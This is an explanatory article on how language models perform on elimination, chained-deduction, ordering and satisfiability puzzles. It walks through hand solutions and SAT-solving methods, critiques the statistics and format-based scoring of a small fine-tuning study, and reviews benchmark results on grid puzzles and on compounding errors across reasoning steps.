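# Language models on satisfiability and ordering puzzles: where they fail and what this shows about learned reasoning

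## The four kinds of puzzle and the steps that solve them

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text one word or piece of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Researchers often test them with logic puzzles, because a puzzle can contain everything needed to solve it and a computer can check the answer. Some models, especially small ones given extra training on a narrow set of examples, do well on puzzles that can be solved by crossing out options until one is left. The same models may fail when they have to decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, who comes before whom in an ordering, or what follows from a long chain of rules. The difference is easier to understand after solving one small puzzle of each kind by hand.

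### Language models and their training

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design that passes the text through a fixed number of layers for each word it produces. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers first expose a model to billions or trillions of examples, while a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to reduce its mistakes. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model broad knowledge but does not specialize it for a particular task. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand solved puzzles. The model may learn how to solve the puzzles, or it may only learn what their answers tend to look like. A good score on more puzzles made the same way does not show which of these it learned.

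A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Writing the steps helps because the model computes each new word from the text so far, so it can use the result of step two when it writes step three. A model that has to answer at once must do all the work inside its layers.

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for desirable outputs and penalises it for others. For example, Science News reported in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* that DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, received a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics or coding problem and 0 otherwise.

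Small reasoning models are often trained differently. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek took existing models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and fine-tuned them on R1's outputs, using about 800,000 samples for most of them. This method, called distillation, worked better than DeepSeek's own attempts to train small models directly by reinforcement learning. Two small models may therefore both write long, careful-looking solutions even though only one of them was rewarded for correct answers during training.

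### Elimination, chains and orderings

The first example is an elimination puzzle. Ida, Jon and Kim each own one pet, and the pets are a cat, a dog and a fish. Ida owns the cat. Jon does not own the dog. Ida's ownership of the cat rules it out for Jon, and the second clue rules out the dog, so Jon must own the fish. That leaves the dog for Kim.

That makes three dependent steps, each using the result of the one before: crossing out the cat, working out Jon's pet, and working out Kim's. The solver makes no assumptions and has two facts to remember, that the cat and the fish are taken. The solver could also skip working out Jon's pet, since neither Ida nor Jon owns the dog and so Kim must.

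Chained deduction has no such shortcut. Suppose P implies Q, Q implies R, R implies S, and P is true. To determine whether S is true, the solver derives Q from P, R from Q, and S from R. This again takes three dependent steps and no assumptions, and the solver needs to remember only the latest result. The general procedure, which computer scientists call forward chaining, is to apply every rule whose conditions hold, add the conclusions to the known facts, and repeat until nothing new appears.

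Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, built a test from such rules, with properties such as "happy" in place of letters. They graded each provable statement by reasoning depth, the number of levels in its shallowest proof, which is three for S in the example above. Their largest problems had 30 properties and 120 rules, so a solver also had to find the few rules that mattered. Negative answers are easy to establish in this kind of puzzle, because if forward chaining stops without deriving a statement, the rules cannot prove it.

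For an ordering puzzle, suppose that Ann is taller than Ben, Cal is taller than Dee, and Ben is taller than Cal. Is Ann taller than Dee? Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cal, so Ann is taller than Cal. Cal is taller than Dee, so Ann is taller than Dee. The solver takes two dependent steps, assumes nothing and carries one fact forward. The clues are out of order, though, and in these steps the solver can't use the second clue until it has connected Ann with Cal.

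Ann and Dee stand three places apart, a gap that psychologists call the symbolic distance. Each further place adds a step for a solver who chains comparisons. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, give an almost identical example about the heights of four people and compare it with the question of whether windmills are larger than toasters. People can answer that question in a single step, however much the sizes differ, because they have learned roughly how large both things are. An ordering puzzle about familiar objects may therefore test what a model remembers, while the same puzzle about invented people tests whether it can chain comparisons.

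### Satisfiability: assuming a value and taking it back

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT for short, is the problem of deciding whether true/false values can be given to variables so that a whole formula comes out true. A formula here is a list of clauses, and a clause is a list of variables or negated variables joined by "or". At least one entry in every clause has to be true. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values achieves this and unsatisfiable if none does. The example has three variables and four clauses:

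(a or b), (a or not b), (not a or c), (not a or not c)

Every clause has two entries, either of which could make it true, so no clause forces a value and the solver has to assume one. Suppose it makes a true. Then (a or b) and (a or not b) hold, but (not a or c) requires c to be true and (not a or not c) requires c to be false. This is a contradiction, so the solver drops the assumption and makes a false. Now (a or b) requires b to be true and (a or not b) requires b to be false. Both values of a lead to a contradiction, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

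The solver used only two operations, unit propagation and backtracking. Unit propagation applies when a clause has only one entry left that could make it true. The solver sets that entry to true, removes every clause this satisfies, deletes the opposite entry from the remaining clauses, then repeats this with the next such clause. Backtracking means assuming a value, following its consequences, and undoing the assumption if they contradict each other.

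*Satisfiability Solvers* (Gomes, Kautz and colleagues, 2008) describes the standard way to combine the two, a procedure from the early 1960s called DPLL after its inventors' initials. DPLL propagates as far as it can. If some clause has lost all its entries, the current branch has failed; if no clauses remain, the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise the procedure picks a variable, assumes a value and starts again on the shorter formula, trying the opposite value if the first one fails. In 2008, the best solvers that could also prove a formula unsatisfiable were still variants of DPLL. Their main addition was to record the cause of each contradiction to avoid repeating it elsewhere, and they could often handle structured problems with more than a million variables.

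In the small example the dependent steps number five: the value of c, the first contradiction, the switch of a to false, the value of b, and the second contradiction. Set beside the other puzzles, the counts look like this:

| Puzzle | Dependent steps | Assumptions | Facts to keep in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination (pets) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Chained deduction (P to S) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordering (Ann and Dee) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
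| SAT (a, b, c) | 5 | 1 | 2, and which one was an assumption |

The step counts depend slightly on what counts as a step, and longer chains could make them arbitrarily large. A more important difference is that the SAT example requires an assumption. In the pet puzzle, the chain and the ordering, everything the solver writes down stays true to the end. In the SAT example, the value of c holds only while a is assumed true, and a solver that still relies on it after backtracking will go wrong. Larger formulas may require assumptions inside assumptions, each with its own results to discard.

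### Checking one assignment and ruling out all of them

Checking whether the formula holds when a, b and c are all true takes four look-ups, one per clause, in any order. The clause (not a or not c) fails, so this assignment is not a solution. But to show that the formula is unsatisfiable, a solver must rule out all eight possible assignments. The search above did this in two branches because each contradiction ruled out four assignments. With 30 variables there are more than a billion assignments, and the number that a single contradiction rules out depends on the formula.

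Without the clause (not a or not c), the formula can be satisfied by setting a and c to true and b to either value. That assignment is quick to check, but no single assignment can show that a formula is unsatisfiable, because the evidence for that is the whole search.

In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024) gave models the same kind of formula in two tasks. In the decision task, a model only had to answer yes or no to whether the formula was satisfiable, so a guess had a fair chance of being right. In the search task, it also had to give a working assignment for each satisfiable formula, which is much harder to do by luck. Both tasks accepted "no" as a full answer for an unsatisfiable formula, so a model that always answered "no" would have got all of those right.

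### How the labels overlap

The four puzzles are named for their wording, but the computations that solve them have much in common. The implication, pet and ordering puzzles can all be written as easy SAT formulas. "P implies Q" is the same condition as the clause (not P or Q), and the fact P is a clause with a single entry. When the chain from P to S is written this way, unit propagation sets Q, R and S in the same three steps as before. The pet puzzle becomes a formula with nine variables, one for each pairing of a person with a pet, and clauses stating that everyone has a pet and that no two people share one. Unit propagation solves this formula and also the ordering puzzle, given a clause for every trio of people stating that if the first is taller than the second and the second is taller than the third, then the first is taller than the third.

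The SAT example can be turned into a chaining problem. It is a case of 2-SAT because each clause has two entries, and a clause such as (not a or c) can be read as "if a, then c". *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a fast method that turns every clause into implications and looks for a variable that leads to its own negation and back again. Here a leads to c, c leads to not a, not a leads to b, and b leads back to a, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

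The method fails on a clause with three entries, because "if not x, then y or z" leaves a choice open. For 3-SAT, where every clause has three entries, nobody knows a fast general method. The difference between two entries and three can look small in everyday rules. A rule that two tasks may not run at the same time needs a clause with two entries, while a rule that at most two of three tasks may run together needs a clause with three.

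A puzzle's wording can hide its kind and the steps that solve it. Hazra and colleagues also presented their 3-SAT formulas as a puzzle about ordering food for a group. One guest likes nachos and ratatouille, dislikes pie, and is content if the order includes something she likes or leaves out something she dislikes. Her condition is the clause (nachos or ratatouille or not pie), but many readers would mistake the puzzle for an elimination puzzle.

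Real elimination puzzles can require backtracking as well. In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated grid puzzles in which a solver must work out who lives in which house, what they drink, what their hobby is and so on. Some can be solved by straight deduction, but many require assumptions that the solver may have to revise. They ran a standard solver on each puzzle and counted its conflicts, the times it reached a contradiction and had to backtrack. Puzzles with no conflicts can usually be solved by forward chaining. The two kinds of clue in the pet example, one that gives a value and one that excludes a value, are enough to make large puzzles with several attributes as hard as 3-SAT in the worst case.

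How hard a puzzle is for a solver depends partly on how it is written as clauses, as Lynce and Ouaknine (2006) showed in *Sudoku as a SAT Problem*. They used two ways to translate 24,260 very hard Sudokus into formulas with 729 variables, one for each combination of a cell and a number. The shorter list of clauses was just enough to define the puzzle. The longer list added clauses that already followed from the others, such as the rule that every number must appear somewhere in each row. Unit propagation alone solved none of the puzzles with the shorter list and 47% with the longer one. When the solver could also test single assumptions, fixing a value whenever its opposite led to a contradiction, it solved 1% with the shorter list and all of them with the longer one.

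The solutions were the same throughout. A person who sees that a 7 fits in only one cell of a row is using the fact that the row must contain a 7. Unit propagation can use that fact only if a clause states it. Some Sudoku puzzles therefore require an assumption and others don't, depending partly on how much the rules state explicitly.

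## A small fine-tuned model's scores by puzzle type

In *Pramana*, Sathish (2026) fine-tuned two small models on solved logic puzzles and broke down the larger model's results by puzzle type. The larger model scored 100% on one group of elimination puzzles and 0% on satisfiability and ordering puzzles. This contrast is based on only ten test problems, and the detailed results in the appendix suggest a different explanation for it.

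### The models and their scores

Both models learned from solutions written in a six-part template, which Sathish took from Navya-Nyaya, a school of Indian logic. The template has sections for classifying what is in doubt, listing the evidence, arguing for an answer in five-step syllogisms, testing that answer by assuming its opposite, checking for five fallacies, and stating the conclusion. A few hundred words come before the final answer.

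The smaller model, Meta's Llama 3.2-3B with 3 billion parameters, had 20 such solutions to learn from. The larger one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is one of the models that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's outputs. Its 55 solutions included the first 20. In both cases Sathish held back a fifth of the solutions to monitor the training. The 55 consisted of ten solutions for each of five puzzle types and five deliberately flawed ones, so a relative shortage of satisfiability or ordering examples cannot explain the 8B model's scores:

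| Type | Correct | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Set operations | 2 of 2 | 16–100% |
| Multi-step deduction | 1 of 2 | 1–99% |
| Constraint satisfaction | 1 of 3 | 1–91% |
| Boolean SAT | 0 of 2 | 0–84% |
| Transitive ordering | 0 of 1 | 0–97.5% |

Sathish took the zeros to suggest "fundamental limitations in handling logical contradictions and ordering relations".

The type names are a poor guide to what the problems require. Both "set operations" problems are elimination puzzles, one matching three people with school subjects and the other matching three subjects with shelves. The "constraint satisfaction" problems are also elimination puzzles, matching people with pets, seats and colours. The model's combined score on these puzzles is 3 of 5. The satisfiability problems may not require any search. Judging by the 3B model's attempt at one of them, it consists of four facts about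 three statements. Unit propagation would solve it without any assumptions, so a wrong answer would not show that a model is unable to backtrack.

### How much ten problems can show

Each interval in the table is the range of true success rates compatible with the score. A model that would solve a fraction p of all satisfiability problems like these fails two in a row with probability (1 − p)². At p = 84% this probability is 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% interval, so two failures rule out only success rates above 84%. One failure on an ordering problem rules out only rates above 97.5%, and two successes on set operations rule out only rates below 16%.

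These are Clopper–Pearson intervals. They contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* and other guides call them conservative, meaning wider than necessary.

The Wilson interval is a common alternative to the exact interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes both, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval for small tests. The Wilson interval is 0 to 66% for the satisfiability problems and 34 to 100% for set operations, so the two ranges still overlap.

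The textbook interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would be much worse here. It has zero width when all answers are right or all are wrong, so a score of 0 of 2 would imply a success rate of exactly 0%. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 problems and found that this interval missed the true rate too often at every size. Even with 100 problems, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They also argue that each sub-task needs its own interval, however large the whole test is. FrontierMath, for example, has about 300 hard mathematics problems, but some of its categories have fewer than three problems.

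A direct comparison is no more conclusive. The model scored 0 of 3 on satisfiability and ordering together, and 2 of 2 on set operations. If puzzle type made no difference, the two successes would be equally likely to fall on any of the ten possible pairs of problems. Only one of those pairs puts both successes in set operations, so Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.1. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05, which no outcome could have reached with groups of three and two. Even 0.1 overstates the evidence, because the test assumes that the comparison was chosen before anyone saw the scores. Comparing all five elimination puzzles with the same three problems gives p = 0.2.

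### How the six failures arose

The appendix lists the result for each problem. In the table below, any entry other than "correct" or "wrong" means there was a fault in the template, and that answer has no score.

| Problem | Type | 8B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | Constraint satisfaction | Correct | No syllogism section |
| Seats | Constraint satisfaction | Invalid type of doubt | Field missing in the test of the opposite |
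| Colours | Constraint satisfaction | Invalid type of doubt | Correct |
| P, Q and R | Boolean SAT | No conclusion section | No fallacy check |
| A and B | Boolean SAT | No fallacy check | Correct |
| School subjects | Set operations | Correct | Field missing in the conclusion |
| Shelves | Set operations | Correct | Invalid syllogism |
| Rain and a cancelled match | Multi-step deduction | Correct | Wrong |
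| P, Q, R and S | Multi-step deduction | No fallacy check | No fallacy check |
| Four people in order | Transitive ordering | Field missing in the conclusion | Wrong |

All six of the 8B model's failures were answers that failed the template check. The scoring program ran this check first and stopped if it found a fault, so it never compared these answers with the correct solutions. The table by type still counts them as wrong.

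Sathish prints two of the six outputs, and the reasoning in both is sound. One is the chain from P to S in the previous section. The model derived Q, R and S in the right order, and Sathish's note on the example marks the answer as correct, but it still counts as a failure because the text stops before the fallacy check. In the other output, the model worked out all four seats correctly but gave the type of doubt as "Vipratipatti Samshaya" (samshaya is Sanskrit for "doubt"), and the program accepted only "Vipratipatti". If both answers are counted as correct, the model scores 2 of 2 on deduction and 2 of 3 on constraint satisfaction.

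The paper contains no output from the 8B model for the satisfiability and ordering problems, so its answers to those three may have been right or wrong. The ordering answer may well have been complete, since the missing field was a justification, which in the template's last section comes after the final answer. (Another table in the paper places the missing field in the first section.)

The 3B model's results are also evidence against a limitation tied to puzzle type. It failed both set operations problems, which the 8B model solved, and solved one of the two satisfiability problems. A table of examples shows its answer to the ordering problem as Alice, Bob, Carol, David, which is correct, but the list of results marks the problem as wrong. If that answer counts as correct, the 3B model did better on satisfiability and ordering than on elimination, the reverse of the 8B model's pattern.

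### Ten correct answers or four

Sathish's headline result for the 8B model is 10 correct answers out of 10, but the scores by type add up to 4 out of 10. The interval printed beside the headline result is 0.51 to 1.0. When all n answers are correct, the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval is n/(n + 3.84), which is 0.72 for ten answers and 0.51 for four. The discrepancy therefore arises because only four answers have a score, and the printed interval is for 4 correct out of those 4.

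The 3B model's result has the same problem. Sathish reports 5 of 10 with an interval of 0.15 to 0.85, but that is the Wilson interval for 2 of 4. The interval for 5 of 10 is 0.24 to 0.76.

So the headline result leaves out the six unscored answers, while the table by type counts them as wrong. Leaving out answers that a program cannot read is harmless when there are few of them. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) also did this, but its program failed to extract an answer from only 1.3% of a sample of 500 responses. In *Pramana*, it removes more than half of the test. Sathish also reports a manual check of all the judgements. If that check found ten correct answers, the model solved both satisfiability problems and the ordering problem, so there is no limitation to explain.

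### Answers that ran out of room

Sathish found that the 8B model's outputs averaged 2,274 tokens (words or pieces of words) on set operations, 3,627 on satisfiability and 4,266 on ordering. Sathish suggests that the outputs may be longer because the model has difficulty with the problem. A limit on output length would produce the same pattern, because a long answer is more likely to hit the limit before the last sections of the template.

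Several details support this explanation. Four of the six failures concern the fallacy check or the conclusion, which are the last two sections. Both printed failures break off mid-sentence. In both, the model used up part of the available length on preliminary reasoning before starting on the template, as one would expect of a model trained on R1's long outputs. The two invalid types of doubt need another explanation, since that field comes first.

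The actual token limit is hard to establish. Sathish names a limit of 256 tokens as a possible cause of the template failures, but the complete answer to the pet puzzle is about 2,200 characters, or roughly 550 tokens, and would not have fitted. The reported lengths are probably in characters rather than tokens, since the average output in a separate comparison is given as more than 1,000 tokens despite a stated limit of 256.

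Scores were low under tight token limits. The fine-tuned 8B model scored 40% with a limit of 256 tokens and between 10% and 30% with a limit of 128, depending on the prompt and how much randomness Sathish allowed in the output. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar problem with another 8B model, Tülu-3-8B-RLVR. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a relatively high share of its outputs had no readable answer at limits from 128 to 512 tokens.

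Difficulty and cut-offs can also combine to cause failures. A harder puzzle may need a longer solution, which hits the length limit. Failure rates would then differ by puzzle type, but a higher limit could remove those failures.

### Template failures and reasoning failures

Sathish gives two incompatible accounts of what a template failure means. In the analysis by puzzle type, Sathish calls format and correctness "perfectly correlated" and says that a faulty template reflects a deeper breakdown in reasoning. But in the next part of the paper, Sathish says that format failures do not correlate with wrong answers. The perfect correlation comes from the scoring, because an answer in a faulty template could not count as correct.

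Still, format errors and wrong answers can be connected. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) asked models to count and reply with a single number. Models broke this format mostly at lengths beyond those they could count reliably, which suggests that losing track of the task also disrupts the format. A token limit caused some of the blank replies, but the pattern held for other format errors and for models that do not write long chains of thought.

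Format failures also vary greatly between tests, even for one model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often text-matching rules failed to find an answer in a model's output. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, the rate was 5% on a set of easy science questions and 47% on MMLU-Pro, a harder test covering many subjects. Scoring these outputs as wrong would create a large gap between the two tests' scores, whether or not the answers were correct.

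A required template can even cause wrong answers. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models hard mathematics problems and compared free step-by-step solutions with solutions in JSON, a format with fixed, named fields. With JSON, the score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53%, largely because its outputs hit the length limit. The score of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 62% to 34%, and the drop remained when Fan quadrupled the limit and no output was cut short. Equally detailed instructions without the fixed fields lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by only about 9 points. When the two models reasoned freely first and filled in the fields afterwards, they regained 80 to 87% of the lost points.

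The format lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores by 4 points on primary-school mathematics, 8 on logical deduction with seven objects and 24 on tracking objects through a series of swaps. Fan imposed the format through instructions and Sathish mainly through training, so these figures may not apply to Sathish's results. But they show that a template can make the differences between puzzle types larger than they would be in free text.

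### The missing baseline and two familiar problems

In Sathish's only direct comparison, the 8B model scored 40% both before and after fine-tuning, while the 3B model rose from 0% to 20%. Both models were tested with the 256-token limit, which puts a model at a disadvantage if it has learned to put its answer at the end of a long template, so the 8B model's lack of measured gain does not show that the training was useless. The paper also gives no scores by puzzle type for the untuned model, so even a real weakness in ordering or satisfiability could have existed before the training.

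Two of the ten test problems, the ordering problem and the chain from P to S, came from the examples that Sathish wrote for training. Their labels, pramana-003 and pramana-005, appear in the list of the first 20 solutions, all of which were also among the 55 for the 8B model. Sathish calls the test held-out but does not state whether these two problems were used for training or for monitoring. Monitoring would be better, but Sathish also used the monitoring problems to choose which version of the model to keep. In either case, the test contained no ordering problem from outside the original collection.

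### Requirements for a breakdown by type

A useful table by puzzle type needs far more problems in each row. A model must fail six out of six problems before an exact 95% interval excludes a success rate of 50%, and about 35 out of 35 before it excludes 10%. If a model's true success rates on two types are 80% and 50%, a tester needs at least 40 problems of each type for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, and at least 80 if the rates are 80% and 60%. Sathish proposes 50 to 100 problems for future tests, or only 10 to 20 for each of the five types.

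Problems of different types also have to match in size and difficulty, or a difference in scores may only reflect a difference in length. A tester can count the dependent steps and assumptions in each problem and compare types at the same counts, over a range of sizes. A standard solver can do much of this counting, as it did for the grid puzzles in *ZebraLogic*. For satisfiability, pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, match even more closely.

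Evaluations need to score answers separately from their format. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) used a second, more lenient score to distinguish wrong answers from missing or unreadable ones. It found that unreadable answers were the most common error for Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning on primary-school mathematics. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports the share of format failures for each experiment. In one experiment, this share rose to 100% for Google's Gemma 3 12B because the model had filled its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. An accuracy score alone would have made this look like a sudden loss of ability. The scoring program also needs checking by hand. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* reports such a check, in which 0.9% of the extracted answers were false positives.

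Finally, each row needs the untuned model's score on the same problems, with the same length limit, as a baseline. A copy trained on plain solutions to the same puzzles would show whether the template helped. The score expected from guessing also matters because it differs between puzzle types. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no satisfiability question, one time in six when matching three people with three pets, and one time in 24 when putting four people in order.

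## Elimination and chains of deduction

Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized language model from 2025, solves almost every elimination puzzle with three houses and three attributes but almost none with six of each, even though the kinds of clues are the same. Larger puzzles take more steps that build on earlier ones, so even a small error rate per step can make most solutions wrong. But some models also fail on deductions of two or three steps, which are too short for chain length to be the main reason.

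### Why small elimination puzzles are easy

A solver can apply a clue such as "Jon does not own the dog" to the list of options immediately, whatever the other clues are. No later clue can bring back an option that has been crossed out, so the order of the steps does not affect the result. In the puzzle about Ida, Jon and Kim, a solver who starts with Jon crosses out the dog, which leaves the cat and the fish, and concludes that he owns the fish after reading that Ida owns the cat. Starting with Ida gives the same answer. A solver who reads a clue too early to use it only has to come back to it later.

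Small puzzles also need few steps and have few possible solutions. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible grids, where N! is the number of ways to arrange N items. Two houses with two attributes give 4 grids, three with three give 216, and six with six give about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

### Larger grids

In larger puzzles, few clues determine a position on their own. "The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker" rules out the last house for the cook and the first for the milk drinker, but the solver can't use it further until other clues narrow down where one of them lives. Lin and colleagues also removed redundant clues from the grid puzzles in ZebraLogic, using a program that started with a full set of true clues and deleted them one at a time as long as the solution stayed unique. A solver who misses a clue therefore often has no other way to reach the answer.

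ZebraLogic has 40 puzzles for each of 25 sizes, from two houses with two attributes to six houses with six attributes. The table below gives the percentage of puzzles that each model solved completely, grouped by the number of possible grids. The first five models date from 2024 or January 2025, and their scores come from Lin and colleagues. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the scores for two July 2025 versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

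| Model | Under 10³ grids | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 97.8 | 85.7 | 48.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 99.4 | 95.7 | 55.0 | 6.5 |

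Llama-3.1-405B has about fifty times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, but it too solved almost none of the puzzles with more than a million possible grids. Qwen3-4B, with a hundredth of Llama-3.1-405B's parameters, did better than it at every puzzle size. Since Qwen3-4B is the smaller model, its advantage probably came from training, though it may partly reflect more exposure to puzzles of this kind.

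Larger grids have longer chains, and they also tend to produce more conflicts, the contradictions that force a standard solver to backtrack. Most of the models Lin and colleagues tested did badly above about 20 conflicts. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote roughly 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict on puzzles below that number, but its reasoning stopped getting longer beyond about 30 conflicts. The drop in the table may therefore come from longer chains, the need to make assumptions, or both.

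Limits on output length distort some of these scores, as they probably did in *Pramana*. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-30B, which writes long chains of thought, scored 21.4% on the second group of puzzles and zero on the two largest. Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning led it to focus on irrelevant details, but they allowed only 4,096 tokens of output, and o1-preview had needed more than 5,000 hidden tokens on average for the same set of puzzles. They also built a harder set, ZebraExtreme, with up to eight houses and ten attributes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored zero on it because it reached the 30,720-token limit on every puzzle before giving a solution.

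The same researchers also separated reading the clues from working out their consequences. In one condition, a model only had to translate each clue into a formal instruction, and a conventional solver did the rest. On the largest ZebraLogic puzzles, Qwen3-30B Instruct rose from 6.5% to 85.5%, and to 88.5% when the solver reported faulty translations back to it. The model had evidently understood most of the clues, so its failures arose mainly in carrying out the deduction. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the translation runs had the same token limit, so the size of the gain is less certain.)

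In June 2026, the best score on the ZebraLogic leaderboard was 91.7%, by OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025. The low scores in the table therefore don't show what a reasoning model can do when it can write out its reasoning at sufficient length.

### Consecutive steps in the zebra puzzle

In *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, Beyer and Reed (2025) looked more closely at where in a solution models go wrong. Their benchmark, Mystery-Zebra, contains 4,250 new grid puzzles and 40 versions of the famous "Einstein" and "Zebra" puzzles. In those two puzzles, five people in five houses differ in nationality, drink, pet and so on.

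For the new puzzles, they measured the share of cells that a model filled in correctly. Random placement gets one cell in n right when each attribute has n items. These are the results for Llama 3.3-70B, the best of the six models tested on this part:

| Items per attribute | One attribute | Seven attributes | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 85% | 50% |
| 3 | 90% | 57% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 29% | 20% |
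| 7 | 56% | 19% | 14% |

Beyer and Reed conclude that the number of items matters most, because its correlation with this model's accuracy was −0.82, against −0.29 for the number of attributes and −0.26 for the difficulty of the clues. But much of that correlation would appear even if a model only guessed, because the score for random placement falls from 50% to 14% as the number of items grows. Llama 3.1-8B, which was close to random on most sizes, had a correlation of −0.83. The table is better evidence that the number of items matters. On puzzles with seven attributes, Llama 3.3-70B scored 35 points above chance with two items and 5 points above chance with seven items.

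To count consecutive steps, Beyer and Reed asked models for the position of one item at a time in the two famous puzzles and sorted the items by how late they appear in published solutions. All models got the first two steps right in every version. After that, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters became unreliable, even on the original puzzles. Larger models were more reliable on the originals but also failed from the third step onward when the names and objects were changed.

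Two steps is a low number, and even that may overstate how far the models can deduce. Both puzzles state that the Norwegian lives in the first house and that the person in the middle house drinks milk, so the first steps may require little more than reading. The models scored high again on some later steps, mostly where only one or two places in a row were still free and a guess was likely to succeed. The study also used only one puzzle for each type of change. It left out R1, the only reasoning model in the rest of the paper, because it took too long to run, so the result describes non-reasoning language models from 2024.

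### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability e, errors at different steps are independent, and the model never repairs an error. Each step then succeeds with probability 1 − e, so all d steps succeed with probability (1 − e)^d.

| Dependent steps | e = 0.05 | e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
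| 50 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

A model that makes an error on 5% of steps would look competent on a three-step puzzle and poor on a 20-step one, even though it reasons the same way on both.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses the formula to calculate how long a chain a model can complete at a given success rate. Setting (1 − e)^d equal to the success rate s gives d = ln s / ln(1 − e). For a 50% chance of success, d is about 14 steps at a 5% error rate per step and 69 steps at 1%. This four-point improvement in per-step accuracy, which a short test might barely detect, makes the chain about five times as long.

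The paper then tests the assumptions with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of words, each with a number. At every turn it gets one word and adds that word's number to a running total. Without written reasoning, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. If they had stayed 99% accurate on each turn, 86% of runs would have been free of errors after 15 turns. But fewer than half of the runs by Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, were still free of errors by then.

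So the error rate is not constant. Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text, since accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even when the researchers replaced all earlier outputs with correct ones. When they inserted wrong totals instead, accuracy fell further. Larger models were just as prone to this effect, but reasoning models were not. The effect does not change the chance of a flawless run, because the first error has already ruled that out, but it makes recovery less likely. *LEAD* (2026) also concludes that larger models make fewer errors per step but that their errors still compound.

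Errors may also cluster in certain puzzles. If a model makes no errors on half of the puzzles and has a 10% error rate per step on the other half, its average rate is still 5%, but it completes 20 steps correctly 56% of the time, compared with 36% if the errors were spread evenly. A single overall score is therefore not enough to work out the error rate per step.

A model that finds and repairs a share c of its errors before they spread lowers its effective error rate per step from e to e(1 − c). Repairing four errors in five reduces a rate of 5% to 1%, which raises the chance of completing 20 steps from 0.36 to 0.82. Elimination puzzles suit self-correction because a mistake often leads to a visible contradiction, such as two people with the same pet.

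Models from 2024 rarely used these opportunities. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check its ZebraLogic answers, and its score rose from 31.7% to 33.0%, then fell to 32.1% after a second check. Checking can also introduce errors. Beyer and Reed examined 20 wrong solutions by R1 and found that it had overwritten correct entries in 35% of them. In a larger sample of wrong solutions from all the models they tested, the final grid contradicted the model's written reasoning 37% of the time.

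When Lin and colleagues let GPT-4o try each puzzle 128 times, it solved 69.1% of them at least once, more than twice its score on a single attempt. Many of its failures were therefore chance errors on puzzles it could solve. This was much less true of the largest grids, where it solved only 7% of the puzzles even with 128 attempts.

Reasoning models can sustain far longer chains. On the running total, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four additions in one turn without writing steps, while R1, which is based on it, completed more than 100. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, completed more than 2,100. At these lengths, compounding errors do not prevent a model from solving an ordinary logic puzzle, provided that each step is as easy as looking up a number and adding it.

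### Brittleness within three steps

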